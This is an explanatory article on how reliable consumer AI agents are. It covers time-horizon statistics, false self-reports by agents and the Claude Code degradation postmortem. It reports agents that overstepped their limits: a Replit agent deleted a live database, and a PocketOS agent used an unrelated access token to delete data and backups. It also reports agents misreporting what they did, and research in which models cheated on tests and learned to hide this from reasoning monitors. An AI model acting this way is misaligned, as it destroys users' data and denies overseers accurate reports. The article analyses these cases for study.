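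Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes on METR's older set of tasks. Someone who wants it to succeed four times out of five, rather than half the time, would therefore have to choose tasks about a tenth as long. Even an 80 percent success rate is poor for an agent that sends messages or spends money.

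METR's logistic curve can be extended, with caution, to short errands. It gives the chance of success on a task of t minutes as 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50 percent horizon, 289 minutes, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Success is 80 percent at 27 minutes, so (27/289)^β = 0.25 and β is about 0.58. For a two-minute task, (2/289)^0.58 is about 0.055, which implies a failure rate of about 5 percent. On the same curve, the model would reach 99 percent success only on tasks that take a person seven seconds or less.

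The seven-second figure can't be taken literally, and the 5 percent figure is also uncertain. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) points out that the 50 and 80 percent horizons come from one curve with only two adjustable numbers, so results on long tasks can shift the estimate for short ones. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon is also wide, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. If so, the drop from 20 percent failures at 27 minutes to 5 percent at two minutes is partly due to the shape of the logistic curve, and the true failure rate for two-minute tasks could be higher or lower.

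Reliably measuring a 99 percent success rate would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of task lengths, according to METR. This matches the 3/n rule, under which an agent that succeeds at all 300 tasks could still have a failure rate as high as 1 percent. Faulty tasks would also have to make up well under 1 percent of the set, or even a perfect agent would appear to fail too often.

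METR's tasks also differ from household errands. The same note reports that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. Dividing Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon by those factors gives roughly three to seven minutes. This conversion is crude, but it suggests that a long horizon in programming is a poor predictor of how well an agent can click through a restaurant's booking page.

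Newer models have much longer horizons. METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, and most of the re-estimated horizons fell within the earlier confidence intervals. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 percent success, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It adds longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that models remain weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).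 METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

### Why failures cluster in particular tasks

At its 50 percent horizon, an agent may succeed consistently at some tasks and fail consistently at others, rather than having an even chance at each. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs had the same outcome every time, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs had been independent.

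Other tests show more variation between runs. In *AgentLens* (2026), a mid-range model was inconsistent on 16 of 32 test cases over five runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that outcomes varied on 18 percent of 50 repeated tasks for the most consistent model and on 46 percent for the least consistent.

Failures cluster by task, so an agent that can do a task often keeps doing it. Thirty successful card purchases are therefore decent evidence that the next one will succeed, but weaker evidence about a task that looks the same to the user and is different for the agent. When an agent fails, rerunning the task can help distinguish a persistent weakness from an unlucky run.

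Clustering also makes it harder to tell whether the risk of failure rises during a task. The philosopher Toby Ord first suggested that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human work, which would give each agent a half-life. He withdrew this in 2026 because the data seemed to show the risk declining as a task went on. Zhao shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can create this impression. The hard tasks account for most of the early failures, so the successes on long tasks come mainly from tasks that were easy for the agent. Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. On METR's older tasks, they suggest that the risk rises within a task for five leading models, but only under assumptions that cannot be checked against the data. On the newer tasks, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

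Repeating a test can also change which agent looks best. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of difficult programming work, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in at least one of five runs on 47 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra on 36. But GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, and Opus 5.5 on only 9. A programmer who can try several times and test each result might prefer Opus 5.5. Someone who gives an agent one chance to book a flight would care more about how many tasks it got right in all five runs.

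### Whether better models will remove the problem

There is good evidence that better models fail less often and succeed more consistently at tasks they can do. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) ran 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks that required a series of dependent requests to other software. When a task counted only if all five runs succeeded, the success rate fell by 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points for the leading models and by 26.3 points for the small model GPT-5.4 mini. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, the most accurate of the five OpenAI agents was also the most consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found fewer rule violations in recent models, although incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common kind.

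The Princeton study also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which seems to contradict *APIFlow-Bench* only because the two measure different things. An agent that fails every time gets a perfect score on Princeton's measure, but to succeed five times out of five on *APIFlow-Bench*, it must be able to do the task. The *APIFlow-Bench* measure is more relevant to someone who wants errands done, and better models score higher on it.

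The Princeton researchers accept that a perfect agent would need no separate measure of reliability. The disagreement is about how close to perfect agents must get, and how soon they will. In *New Paper*, a post about the February version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that high-stakes autonomous work requires an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.999 percent. They acknowledge that a straight line through their results would reach full reliability in three years, but they expect going from 99 to 99.9 percent to be as hard as going from 90 to 99. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that OpenAI's own data on internal research tasks, measured at an 80 percent success rate, show much slower growth from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart. This is evidence that progress on messy work is slower, not that it has stopped.

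Fewer failures are still an improvement, but the remaining ones may be harder to anticipate. A user who gives an agent 20 errands a week will see two failures a week at 90 percent accuracy, and may soon learn which errands to avoid. At 99 percent, the user will see one failure every five weeks, and at 99.9 percent about one a year, which is too few to show a pattern. In its note, METR also expects that an agent needing human help half as often will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work. That is reasonable for professional tasks, but the note includes no measurements of it.

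Users may also check less as failures become rarer. In an invented example, an agent fails on 10 percent of its errands, and its owner checks nine results out of ten and catches every failure among them. One errand in 100 then goes wrong unnoticed. If a better model fails on only 2 percent but the owner now checks only two results out of ten, the figure rises to 1.6 in 100. Unnoticed failures can therefore increase if checking falls far enough, even though the owner has far fewer failures to repair. How much real users relax will differ from person to person. Dinesh was still checking the guest list even after Muse had handled the rest of the party well.

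The three cases in the Journal also differ in how much a better model would help. A better model would probably tell two children with the same first name apart, and it might notice that two chat groups have similar names and ask which one Mac meant. Benning's problem, if her explanation is right, lay partly in the software that sends approval links. A more careful model might have waited for her answer anyway, but a later mistake could still have got through the gap in the approval rule. A rule that covered every order, however the customer paid, would have stopped the purchase even with the model she had.

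## Assistants that gave false accounts of what they had done

When an agent does something unexpected, its owner will usually ask it why, as Shane Mac did when his bank balances appeared in his company's Slack and Summer Yue did after her agent deleted her email. The answer is a self-report, which is anything an agent says, during or after a run, about what it did and why. A self-report is often the only explanation available to someone who can't read a trace. In three cases from the autumn of 2026, the self-report was at least partly wrong.

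Business Insider first reported two such cases, both involving Instinct, in September. One user's agent said it had used a saved session, which would mean the user was still logged in to the website. In fact, it had read a login code from the user's email. Anyone who believed the agent might think that logging out of the website would end its access. But an agent that reads login codes may be able to get back into any site that emails them, until the owner cuts off its access to the mailbox. In the other case, Instinct described a photo that nobody had sent, so it could not have been misreading a picture.

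In the third case, Matt Smith, of the investment firm Rebellionaire, received 72 eggs he had not wanted, as Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*. Smith published a screenshot of his conversation with the agent, which told him it had put four cartons of 18 in the cart he had checked out. When he demanded an explanation, the agent replied that it had no good answer and could find no note on why it chose four. It then suggested it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of his shopping list. Smith pointed out that the list had no such line, and the agent wrote, "Then I added them without any reason, and that's on me."

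### How a model answers "why did you do that?"

The harness sends this question to the model like any other message, along with whatever the context window now holds. The model then writes a likely continuation of that text. It has no record of the reason for the earlier step unless the reasoning text from that step is still in the context window.

In the invented dentist example, the owner might ask, "Why did you cancel Friday?" The model can read the original request, the tool calls and their results. It may not be able to read its earlier reasoning ("Cancel first"), because some systems drop reasoning from the context after a turn ends. After compaction, it may have only a summary of the request. Without its earlier reasoning, the model has roughly the same written evidence as a stranger who opens the file on the owner's computer.

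An agent's account of what it did can mix recorded facts, inferences and inventions. "I cancelled the Friday appointment before I searched for a new one" is a recorded fact, because the trace contains both tool calls in that order. "I probably treated rescheduling as cancelling and then rebooking" is a reasonable inference. "The practice doesn't allow two bookings at once" would be an invention, because nothing in the trace shows such a rule. An agent can write all three in the same confident tone, and the invented rule is the most satisfying explanation.

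People also construct reasons after the fact. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position had influenced their choice, nearly all said it had not.

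The egg agent's statements can be sorted in the same way.

| What the agent said | Kind of statement | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
| It put four cartons of 18 in the cart that Smith checked out | Read from the record | The shop's order history |
| It could find no note on why it chose four | Read from the record, if it really searched | The trace of the search, and the notes themselves |
| It misread the line for eggs in the photo | An inference that relies on an invented line | The photo |
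| It added the eggs without any reason | An inference from Smith's correction | No ordinary record could establish this |

The first statement fits the delivery, since four times 18 is 72. If it is also right that Smith checked out the cart himself, he had a chance to see the eggs before he paid, and a clearer checkout page might have prevented the order.

The second statement was the most useful answer the agent gave, although it explained nothing. Smith could learn from it that the agent's notes contained no reason and that he would have to look elsewhere. The agent then guessed anyway that it had misread a photo. That is a sensible hypothesis for a wrong grocery order in general, but here it depended on a line that, according to Smith, did not exist.

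"Without any reason" goes too far in the other direction, because the mistake could have had a cause even though there was no note. A previous order, a stored preference or a product that the shop's website recommended could have put eggs into the model's context, and the trace might show which. Smith called the mistake a hallucination, which is a name for this type of error but doesn't explain where the eggs came from.

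The same distinction helps with the Instinct login. If the tool call that read the email was still in the context window, the model misreported a record that contained the correct answer. If the call had dropped out, the model filled the gap with a common explanation, since websites often do keep people logged in. The user would see the same false sentence in either case, but the first fault calls for a more accurate model or a check of its answers against the trace, and the second calls for a harness that keeps the relevant records available.

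### Confessions

A false self-report can itself cause harm. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying out the product. The agent told him that the data could not be recovered, but he tried to restore it anyway and succeeded. If he had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt the data by hand when he could have restored it in minutes.

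The agent's statement that the deleted database could not be recovered was false. Windows Central writes that the agent tried to hide what it had done and lied about it, but a false statement does not show an intention to deceive. Deleted databases are often unrecoverable, so a model can easily write that this one is without checking. Distinguishing a lie from a mistake would require evidence that the model had contrary information when it answered, such as a tool result showing that a backup existed.

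The agent that deleted PocketOS's data in April 2026 seemed far more candid. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the programming tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the agent found a mismatch in login credentials during a routine task and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It used an access token it found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live data and the backups.

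When Crane asked why, the agent wrote a long confession. It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. It also said that it had not verified this or read Railway's documentation, and that Crane had never asked it to delete anything. It quoted one of its rules and concluded that it had "violated every principle I was given".

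Much of the confession can be checked against records. The chat would show whether Crane asked for a deletion, and the trace would show whether the agent opened the documentation first. The guess about staging is harder to confirm because it concerns why the model acted. If the reasoning text from before the deletion contains that assumption, the confession is accurate on this point. If it doesn't, the agent may have inferred a likely mistake from the outcome.

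The most severe claims in the agent's confession are the least reliable. The agent quoted a rule that prohibits destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code. Deleting a volume at Railway is not a git command, so the agent broke the spirit of the rule but not its wording. Its claim to have violated "every principle" is an exaggeration that no record could support.

TechRadar's *It took 9 seconds* reports that Crane placed much of the blame on Railway. He had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also delete live data. Railway asked for no confirmation, and it stored the backups on the same volume as the live data. Railway's chief executive later helped restore the data, and the company changed its software to delay such deletions. An owner who relied on the confession alone would probably have given the agent stricter instructions, though the agent's reply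 suggests that it had already been told never to guess.

A fluent apology is also weak evidence because models tend to accept blame when a user challenges them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues asked models factual questions and then challenged their answers, including correct ones. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. That model is several generations old, and newer ones may defend correct answers more often. But the owner's question may still suggest what the agent should confess, as Yue's message did.

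### Whether reasoning text mentions what influenced the model

Unlike a confession, a model's reasoning text is written before the model acts and before anyone has complained. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether that text reveals what influenced the model's answer. Models received the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at one of the answers, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it or a block of metadata that contained it. If a model chose the hinted option only when the hint was present, the hint had probably changed its answer. The researchers then checked whether the reasoning text mentioned the hint, and corrected for answers that would have switched by chance.

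Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39 percent. The figures were 20 and 29 percent when using the hint would have been improper, for example because the prompt described the answer as obtained through unauthorised access. The texts that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models did not leave it out for brevity.

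In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model in six settings that rewarded it for choosing a wrong answer suggested by a hint. The model learned to choose that answer on more than 99 percent of the questions. In five of the six settings, it mentioned the hint less than 2 percent of the time, and it sometimes wrote an elaborate argument for the wrong answer instead.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), another Anthropic study, traces what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it gave a false account of a calculation. The researchers asked it for 5 × cos(23423) rounded down, which it could not work out reliably, and told it that the user had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and confirmed the user's answer. With the number in radians, the cosine is about 0.755 and the correct answer is 3. The model's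 internal activity showed that it had started from the 4 and worked backwards to a cosine that would produce it. The reasoning text looks like an ordinary calculation, and only the wrong cosine might make a reader suspicious.

METR objected that hints like the professor's opinion are too easy to be a fair test, because a model can adopt "the answer is A" without writing anything down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR made the hints so complicated that the model had to work them out in its reasoning text before it could use them. The text then almost always showed the model doing so.

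The two results are compatible, and an agent's errands involve both kinds of influence. A plan to compare twelve flights under three conditions is hard to carry out without writing some of it down, so it will probably show up in the reasoning text. A stored note that the owner prefers mornings is more like the professor's opinion, because it can influence a search without appearing in the reasoning. The number of egg cartons is another small choice of this kind, and even the complete reasoning text from Smith's agent might not have explained why it chose four.

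Reasoning text can help reveal misconduct even when it is incomplete. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to detect when another cheated on programming tasks, for instance by making tests pass without solving the problem. A monitor with access to the reasoning text caught 95 percent of the cheating, compared with 60 percent for one given only actions and outputs. The researchers then trained the model with penalties for reasoning that the monitor flagged. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote about it. Reasoning text is therefore most informative when developers have not trained the model to make it look good.

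OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning generally made it easier for a monitor to predict a model's behaviour. It helped further to ask the model a follow-up question after the task and let the monitor read both the answer and the reasoning behind it. This is some of the best evidence that questioning a model after a task can reveal information. However, the monitor could read the raw reasoning, which Anthropic and OpenAI withhold from ordinary users.

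Results from 2025 may not hold for the models people use now. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable, which means that a reader can learn less from it about what the model is doing. A more capable model can do more without writing out the steps, which would be consistent with METR's finding that reasoning text is most revealing when the model needs it to complete the task.

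### How much models can report about their own workings

A model's account of what it did is harder to trust because the model may not be able to observe its own computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model reached 95 by combining two routes that ran at the same time. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other worked out that the last digit must be 5 because the two numbers ended in 6 and 9. When asked how it had found the answer, the model instead said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

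The model described the method children learn at school, which was presumably explained many times in its training text. Its answer to the sum was correct, but it had not used that method. So an agent's success at an errand doesn't show that it can explain how it did it. The study's tracing method produces a simplified picture of the model, and the researchers say it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

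In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey looked for cases in which a model does have access to its internal states. He first recorded the model's pattern of activity for a concept, for example by comparing its responses to the same text in capital letters and in lower case. He then added this pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. When he added the pattern for capital letters, the model said it noticed something related to loudness or shouting. It had no text to read this from, so the information must have come from its internal activity.

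Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, detected and named the injected concept in only about 20 percent of trials, even at the most favourable strength and position. It usually missed weak injections, and strong ones could make its answers incoherent. The model almost never claimed to notice anything when Lindsey injected nothing, so a positive report was informative even though the absence of one was not.

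In the same study, Lindsey also tested a question closer to one an owner would ask. Lindsey put an unrelated word into the model's reply, such as "bread" in response to a sentence about a crooked painting, and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually said it was an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before the word appeared, the model more often said it had meant to write the word, and it could make up a reason.

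This result supports both sides of the argument about self-reports. The model's answer depended on its earlier internal activity as well as the visible text, so the model did have some access to what it had been "thinking". But the researcher had chosen the word, and the reason the model gave for choosing it was made up. An agent asked about an odd purchase might similarly be right that it "meant" to buy the item but wrong about why.

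*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Morris and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that models can also describe some of their own preferences quite well. The researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices, such as between flats or holidays, according to randomly chosen weights. One model might be trained to give ceiling height a lot of weight and window size very little. The training examples showed only the choices, not the weights. When asked how much each feature mattered to them, the models gave answers that matched the trained weights moderately well. Further training on such questions made the reports more accurate, even for decisions that this training had not covered. This suggests that developers could improve self-reports, at least about stable preferences. Explaining why an agent chose four cartons on one particular day is a different task, and there are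 no known weights to check that explanation against.

### What counts as a check

A self-report is often a good place to start. An agent can go through hundreds of tool calls in seconds and point to the one that matters, which a shop owner who has never programmed could not do. Smith's agent gave the right number of cartons. The PocketOS agent described a deletion that Crane also described, although the two accounts are not fully independent if he learned some of the details from the agent. Self-reports based on a readable record may well be correct most of the time, but none of the experiments above measured how often consumer agents correctly answer questions about their own actions.

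To check a self-report, an owner needs evidence other than what the model writes when asked. The website's login history would help with the Instinct login, because a new login normally appears there and continued use of a saved session does not. The owner can check the shop's order history for the number of cartons, the photo of the list for a line about eggs, and the sent folder for an email. The harness's trace also counts if the owner sees the stored tool calls and not the agent's retelling of them.

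An agent's assurance that it is sure, an apology, or a wealth of detail does not show that its account is true. Instinct could have described the photo in any amount of detail even though the photo did not exist. If an agent gives a different reason each time it is asked, at least some of its answers must be incomplete or wrong. But if it gives the same reason ten times, it may be making the same plausible guess from the same text. A second model that reads only the explanation can judge whether it is coherent, but not whether it is true.

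Owners can check a self-report more easily if they ask for evidence before reasons. "Which line of my list did you read as eggs?" is a better question than "Why did you buy eggs?" because the answer refers to something the owner can look at. An explanation that cites particular steps in the trace has the same advantage. The agent can still cite a line that isn't there, but the owner can quickly see that it's missing.

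Testing a claim about causes usually requires an experiment. To test whether the photo caused the eggs to appear, someone could give the same agent the photo 20 times and the same list as typed text 20 times, each in a new session and without letting it pay. Suppose eggs appeared in six of the runs with the photo and in none with the text. If the format made no difference, the chance that all six runs with eggs would be photo runs is C(20,6)/C(40,6), or about 1 percent. That would be good evidence that the photo contributed, whatever the agent said about it.

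Such a test works less well for rare failures. If the agent adds unwanted eggs in 3 percent of runs, the chance of seeing none in 20 runs is 0.97^20, or about 54 percent, so a clean result would be weak evidence. The copy of the situation must include the stored notes, the order history and the shop's pages as they were on the day, since any of them could have been the real cause. Customers can rarely recreate all of this, though a company that runs the agent sometimes can.

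A report can mislead by omission even when every sentence in it is true. For example, an OpenAI agent's final report left out the source of its funds. Checking the report line by line would not reveal such a gap. The owner would have to start with a complete list from elsewhere, such as a bank statement or the sent folder, and compare each entry with the report.

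## Six weeks of degraded Claude Code: a cause users could not see

In March and April 2026, many Claude Code users complained that the agent had become careless and forgetful, although they were using it as before. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes the company had made to its own software, rather than to a fault in the models. The changes also affected Claude Cowork, a related agent for office work, and the kit developers use to build their own agents, but not the interface through which other programs call the models directly.

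| Change | In effect | Models affected | Symptoms | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | Anthropic restored the higher default |
| Caching bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd tool choices, usage limits that ran out early | Version 2.1.101 |
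| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Poorer code | Version 2.1.116 removed the instruction |

Users therefore had different problems at different times. Someone who always started fresh sessions avoided the caching bug, but someone who had manually chosen a high effort level could still run into it. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who had set effort to the maximum and still found that the agent ignored instructions and repeated mistakes. The lower default effort level can't explain his experience, but the caching bug could if he was returning to idle sessions.

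### The effort setting and the length limit

The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks. Anthropic now calls this the wrong tradeoff.

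This was the easiest of the three changes for users to discover. Anthropic announced it in a dialog box in Claude Code and later added notices at startup and a menu for changing the level. Most users kept the medium setting anyway. In a Hacker News thread in early April, one commenter wrote that he learned of the new default only after output quality had collapsed, and that he lost perhaps a day of work as a result.

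The instruction to write less was part of the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness sends to the model with the user's request. Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so Anthropic told it to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

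Anthropic doesn't explain why shorter messages led to worse code. One possibility is that the model later rereads what it wrote between tool calls, so shorter messages leave it with less to work from.

### How the caching bug worked

With each request, the harness sends the model the whole conversation again, normally including the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic caches a processed copy of this text for a limited time to avoid processing it again with every message. If the user goes to lunch, the copy expires, and the system has to process everything again when the next message arrives. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme case described by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code. In a session with 900,000 tokens, a single message after an idle hour could use up a significant part of a customer's allowance.

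Anthropic wanted to make that message cheaper. After an idle hour, the system had to process the conversation again anyway, so the harness was meant to clear out the older reasoning once and then go back to keeping it as usual. Because of the bug, every later request in that session caused Anthropic's servers to discard all but the most recent block of reasoning.

Suppose the shop owner who maintains her website with Claude Code comes back from lunch and asks it to tidy up her files. The agent opens the checkout page, finds that it still uses an old price list, and decides in its reasoning to keep the list. A few steps later, the model still has a record of opening the page, but the reasoning is gone. It may open the page again, which would look repetitive to the owner, or delete the price list, which would look careless.

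The agent carried on because nothing in the system treated the missing reasoning as an error. The user's messages, the tool calls and their results were still in the context window, and a model can write a plausible next step from those alone. A user who sent another message while the agent was using a tool unknowingly made the problem worse, because the message started a new turn and the agent lost even the reasoning for the work in progress. Yue believed that compaction had removed her instruction from her agent's context, whereas this bug removed the agent's own reasoning.

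Anthropic says it believes the bug also caused a problem that had seemed unrelated, usage limits running out too fast. The system can reuse a cached copy only if the new request begins with the same text as the stored one. Each time the harness dropped a block of reasoning, the text no longer matched, and the system had to process much of the conversation again. As a result, some customers probably used more tokens because of a change intended to reduce token use.

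### What users could find in their own records

A user could look up the effort level and version number, and could see token use rising. The session file could show that the agent kept reopening the same file, and its message timestamps could show an idle hour before the trouble began. Someone who knew about the caching bug could have recognised it from this combination, but to anyone else it would have looked like an ordinary run of poor results.

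The file would probably not have shown that reasoning was missing, because the harness had the servers discard it on the way to the model, and a local copy of the conversation could still look complete. According to Anthropic's *Changelog*, version 2.1.111 added an option to log the full text of requests and responses, but it came out on 16 April, six days after the fix for the caching bug. A user who turned the option on that day might have found the 25-word limit in the system prompt, but would also have had to suspect that the limit was harmful, which weeks of testing at Anthropic had not revealed.

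Users couldn't have learned about these problems from the release notes either. Anthropic listed dozens of fixes in version 2.1.101, including one for screen flicker, but none of the entries describes the dropped reasoning. The entries for 16 April do not mention the length limit.

The most ambitious attempt to find the cause from users' records was posted on GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs, under the name of Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD. It covered 6,852 session files, 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls. According to this analysis, from late February into early March Claude Code went from reading several files before a change to editing almost immediately. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* adds that the number of times a script caught the agent giving up early, dodging responsibility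 or asking for unnecessary permission rose from zero in early March to about 10 a day.

Cherny, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that the analysis had probably misread some of the data. Since February, Claude Code had hidden the model's reasoning by default, and local transcripts no longer contained the raw text, so an analysis could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. He also pointed to the lower effort setting and to a February change that let Opus 4.6 determine how long to reason.

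His objection weakens the claims about how deeply the model was reasoning. It does not affect the shift from reading to editing, because the files still recorded every tool call. But part of that shift came before 4 March, so the three changes in the postmortem cannot explain all of it. The earlier part may have come from the February change or from a change in the team's work. The analysis showed that the agent was behaving differently on one team's projects, but it could not identify the caching bug. That bug was active when Cherny replied, and he did not mention it.

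Few users could have repeated the exercise. A commenter in the same thread, who claimed to have written the report, said Claude Code deletes old sessions by default, so most people had already lost their logs from before the decline. The commenter still had older logs and could compare the two periods.

Asking the agent was no substitute for these records. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that the analyst Patrick Moorhead asked Claude to assess the complaints. Claude replied that Anthropic had made real changes that reduced its default depth of reasoning, but that talk of secret degradation went too far. This was a reasonable summary of the public debate, but a model cannot inspect its provider's software, and nothing in the quoted answer pointed to the caching bug, which Anthropic had fixed six days earlier without announcing it.

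### Why one user cannot detect a small decline

Suppose an agent's success rate falls from 90 to 87 percent. These rates are illustrative, since Anthropic has not published success rates for its customers' tasks, and its 3 percent drop came from a single evaluation. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates before and after the change, the number of independent runs needed on each side is approximately:

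n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent when nothing has changed. The value 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance (the test's "power") of detecting the decline if it is real. With rates of 0.90 and 0.87, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.2031 / 0.0009, or about 1,770 runs before the change and as many after it.

A user who gives the agent 20 tasks a day would need almost three months of results from each period, but the length limit was in force for only four days. In that time, the user would assign 80 tasks and could expect about ten failures instead of eight. Chance alone typically moves the difference between two such periods by about four failures. About a third of affected users would see no increase, and about 18 percent of unaffected users would see at least four more failures in the second period than in the first.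 A forum with thousands of members could therefore receive many sincere complaints from users whose agent had not changed.

Axios mentions another explanation that circulated at the time, that users had got used to the tool and begun to notice its flaws. This may be true of some users, but it would not explain why usage limits ran out faster, and the postmortem shows that there were other causes.

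The formula is also a reason to be careful with some of the press evidence. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 percent of coding tasks, up from 51 percent for Opus 4.1. Reliably telling those two rates apart would take about 39,000 independent runs of each model. The tests also compare two models, so they are not evidence about changes to the harness.

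Large declines are much easier to detect. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 90 to 70 percent takes only about 59 runs on each side. The caching bug may have caused a decline of that size, but only in sessions that had been idle. Suppose success fell to 70 percent in those sessions and they made up 15 percent of all runs. The overall success rate would then be 0.85 × 90 + 0.15 × 70, or 87 percent. A user who compared all runs would need 1,770 on each side to detect the decline. Comparing only the resumed sessions would reduce that to 59, but most users had no reason to separate them from other runs.

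### Why Anthropic struggled too

Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the caching bug, even though it can read its own code and run far more tests than any customer. When it began looking into complaints in early March, it had trouble distinguishing them from the usual variation in feedback. The changes affected different groups of users on different schedules, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline.

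At first, neither the company's evaluations nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the problems. The caching bug cannot appear if every test starts in a fresh session.

Two unrelated experiments then hid the bug from the engineers looking for it. One was an internal server experiment with message queuing. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most terminal sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version customers had. The faulty code had also passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated tests. Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic later gave it the code and the necessary context from related projects, but Opus 4.6 did not.

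Anthropic describes idle sessions as a corner case, a rare combination of conditions. Willison (2026) reports in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he had 11 sessions open on his computer that he had left for an hour or more, after closing dozens of others a few days earlier. He estimates that he spends more time in such sessions than in new ones. He is an unusually heavy user, but heavy users also complained the most. Anthropic has not said what share of sessions the bug affected.

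### How many reports did what one user could not

If 500 users each recorded the results of 20 runs before a change and 20 after it, they would have 10,000 runs on each side, more than five times the number needed to detect the illustrative three-point decline. Complaints on a forum are much weaker evidence, because people post when something goes wrong and nobody counts the successful runs. A sudden rise in complaints can still give a company reason to look for a cause, and many descriptions of the same symptom can help it decide where to start.

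A reproducible example is more valuable than another complaint because it can remove the need for statistics. The model's choices vary from run to run, but the bug in the harness was consistent. Once a session had been idle for an hour with the bug active, every later request discarded reasoning. An engineer who could reproduce this and read the requests might need only one session to see the bug. A customer with the same session would see only its effects, mixed with the model's ordinary variation.

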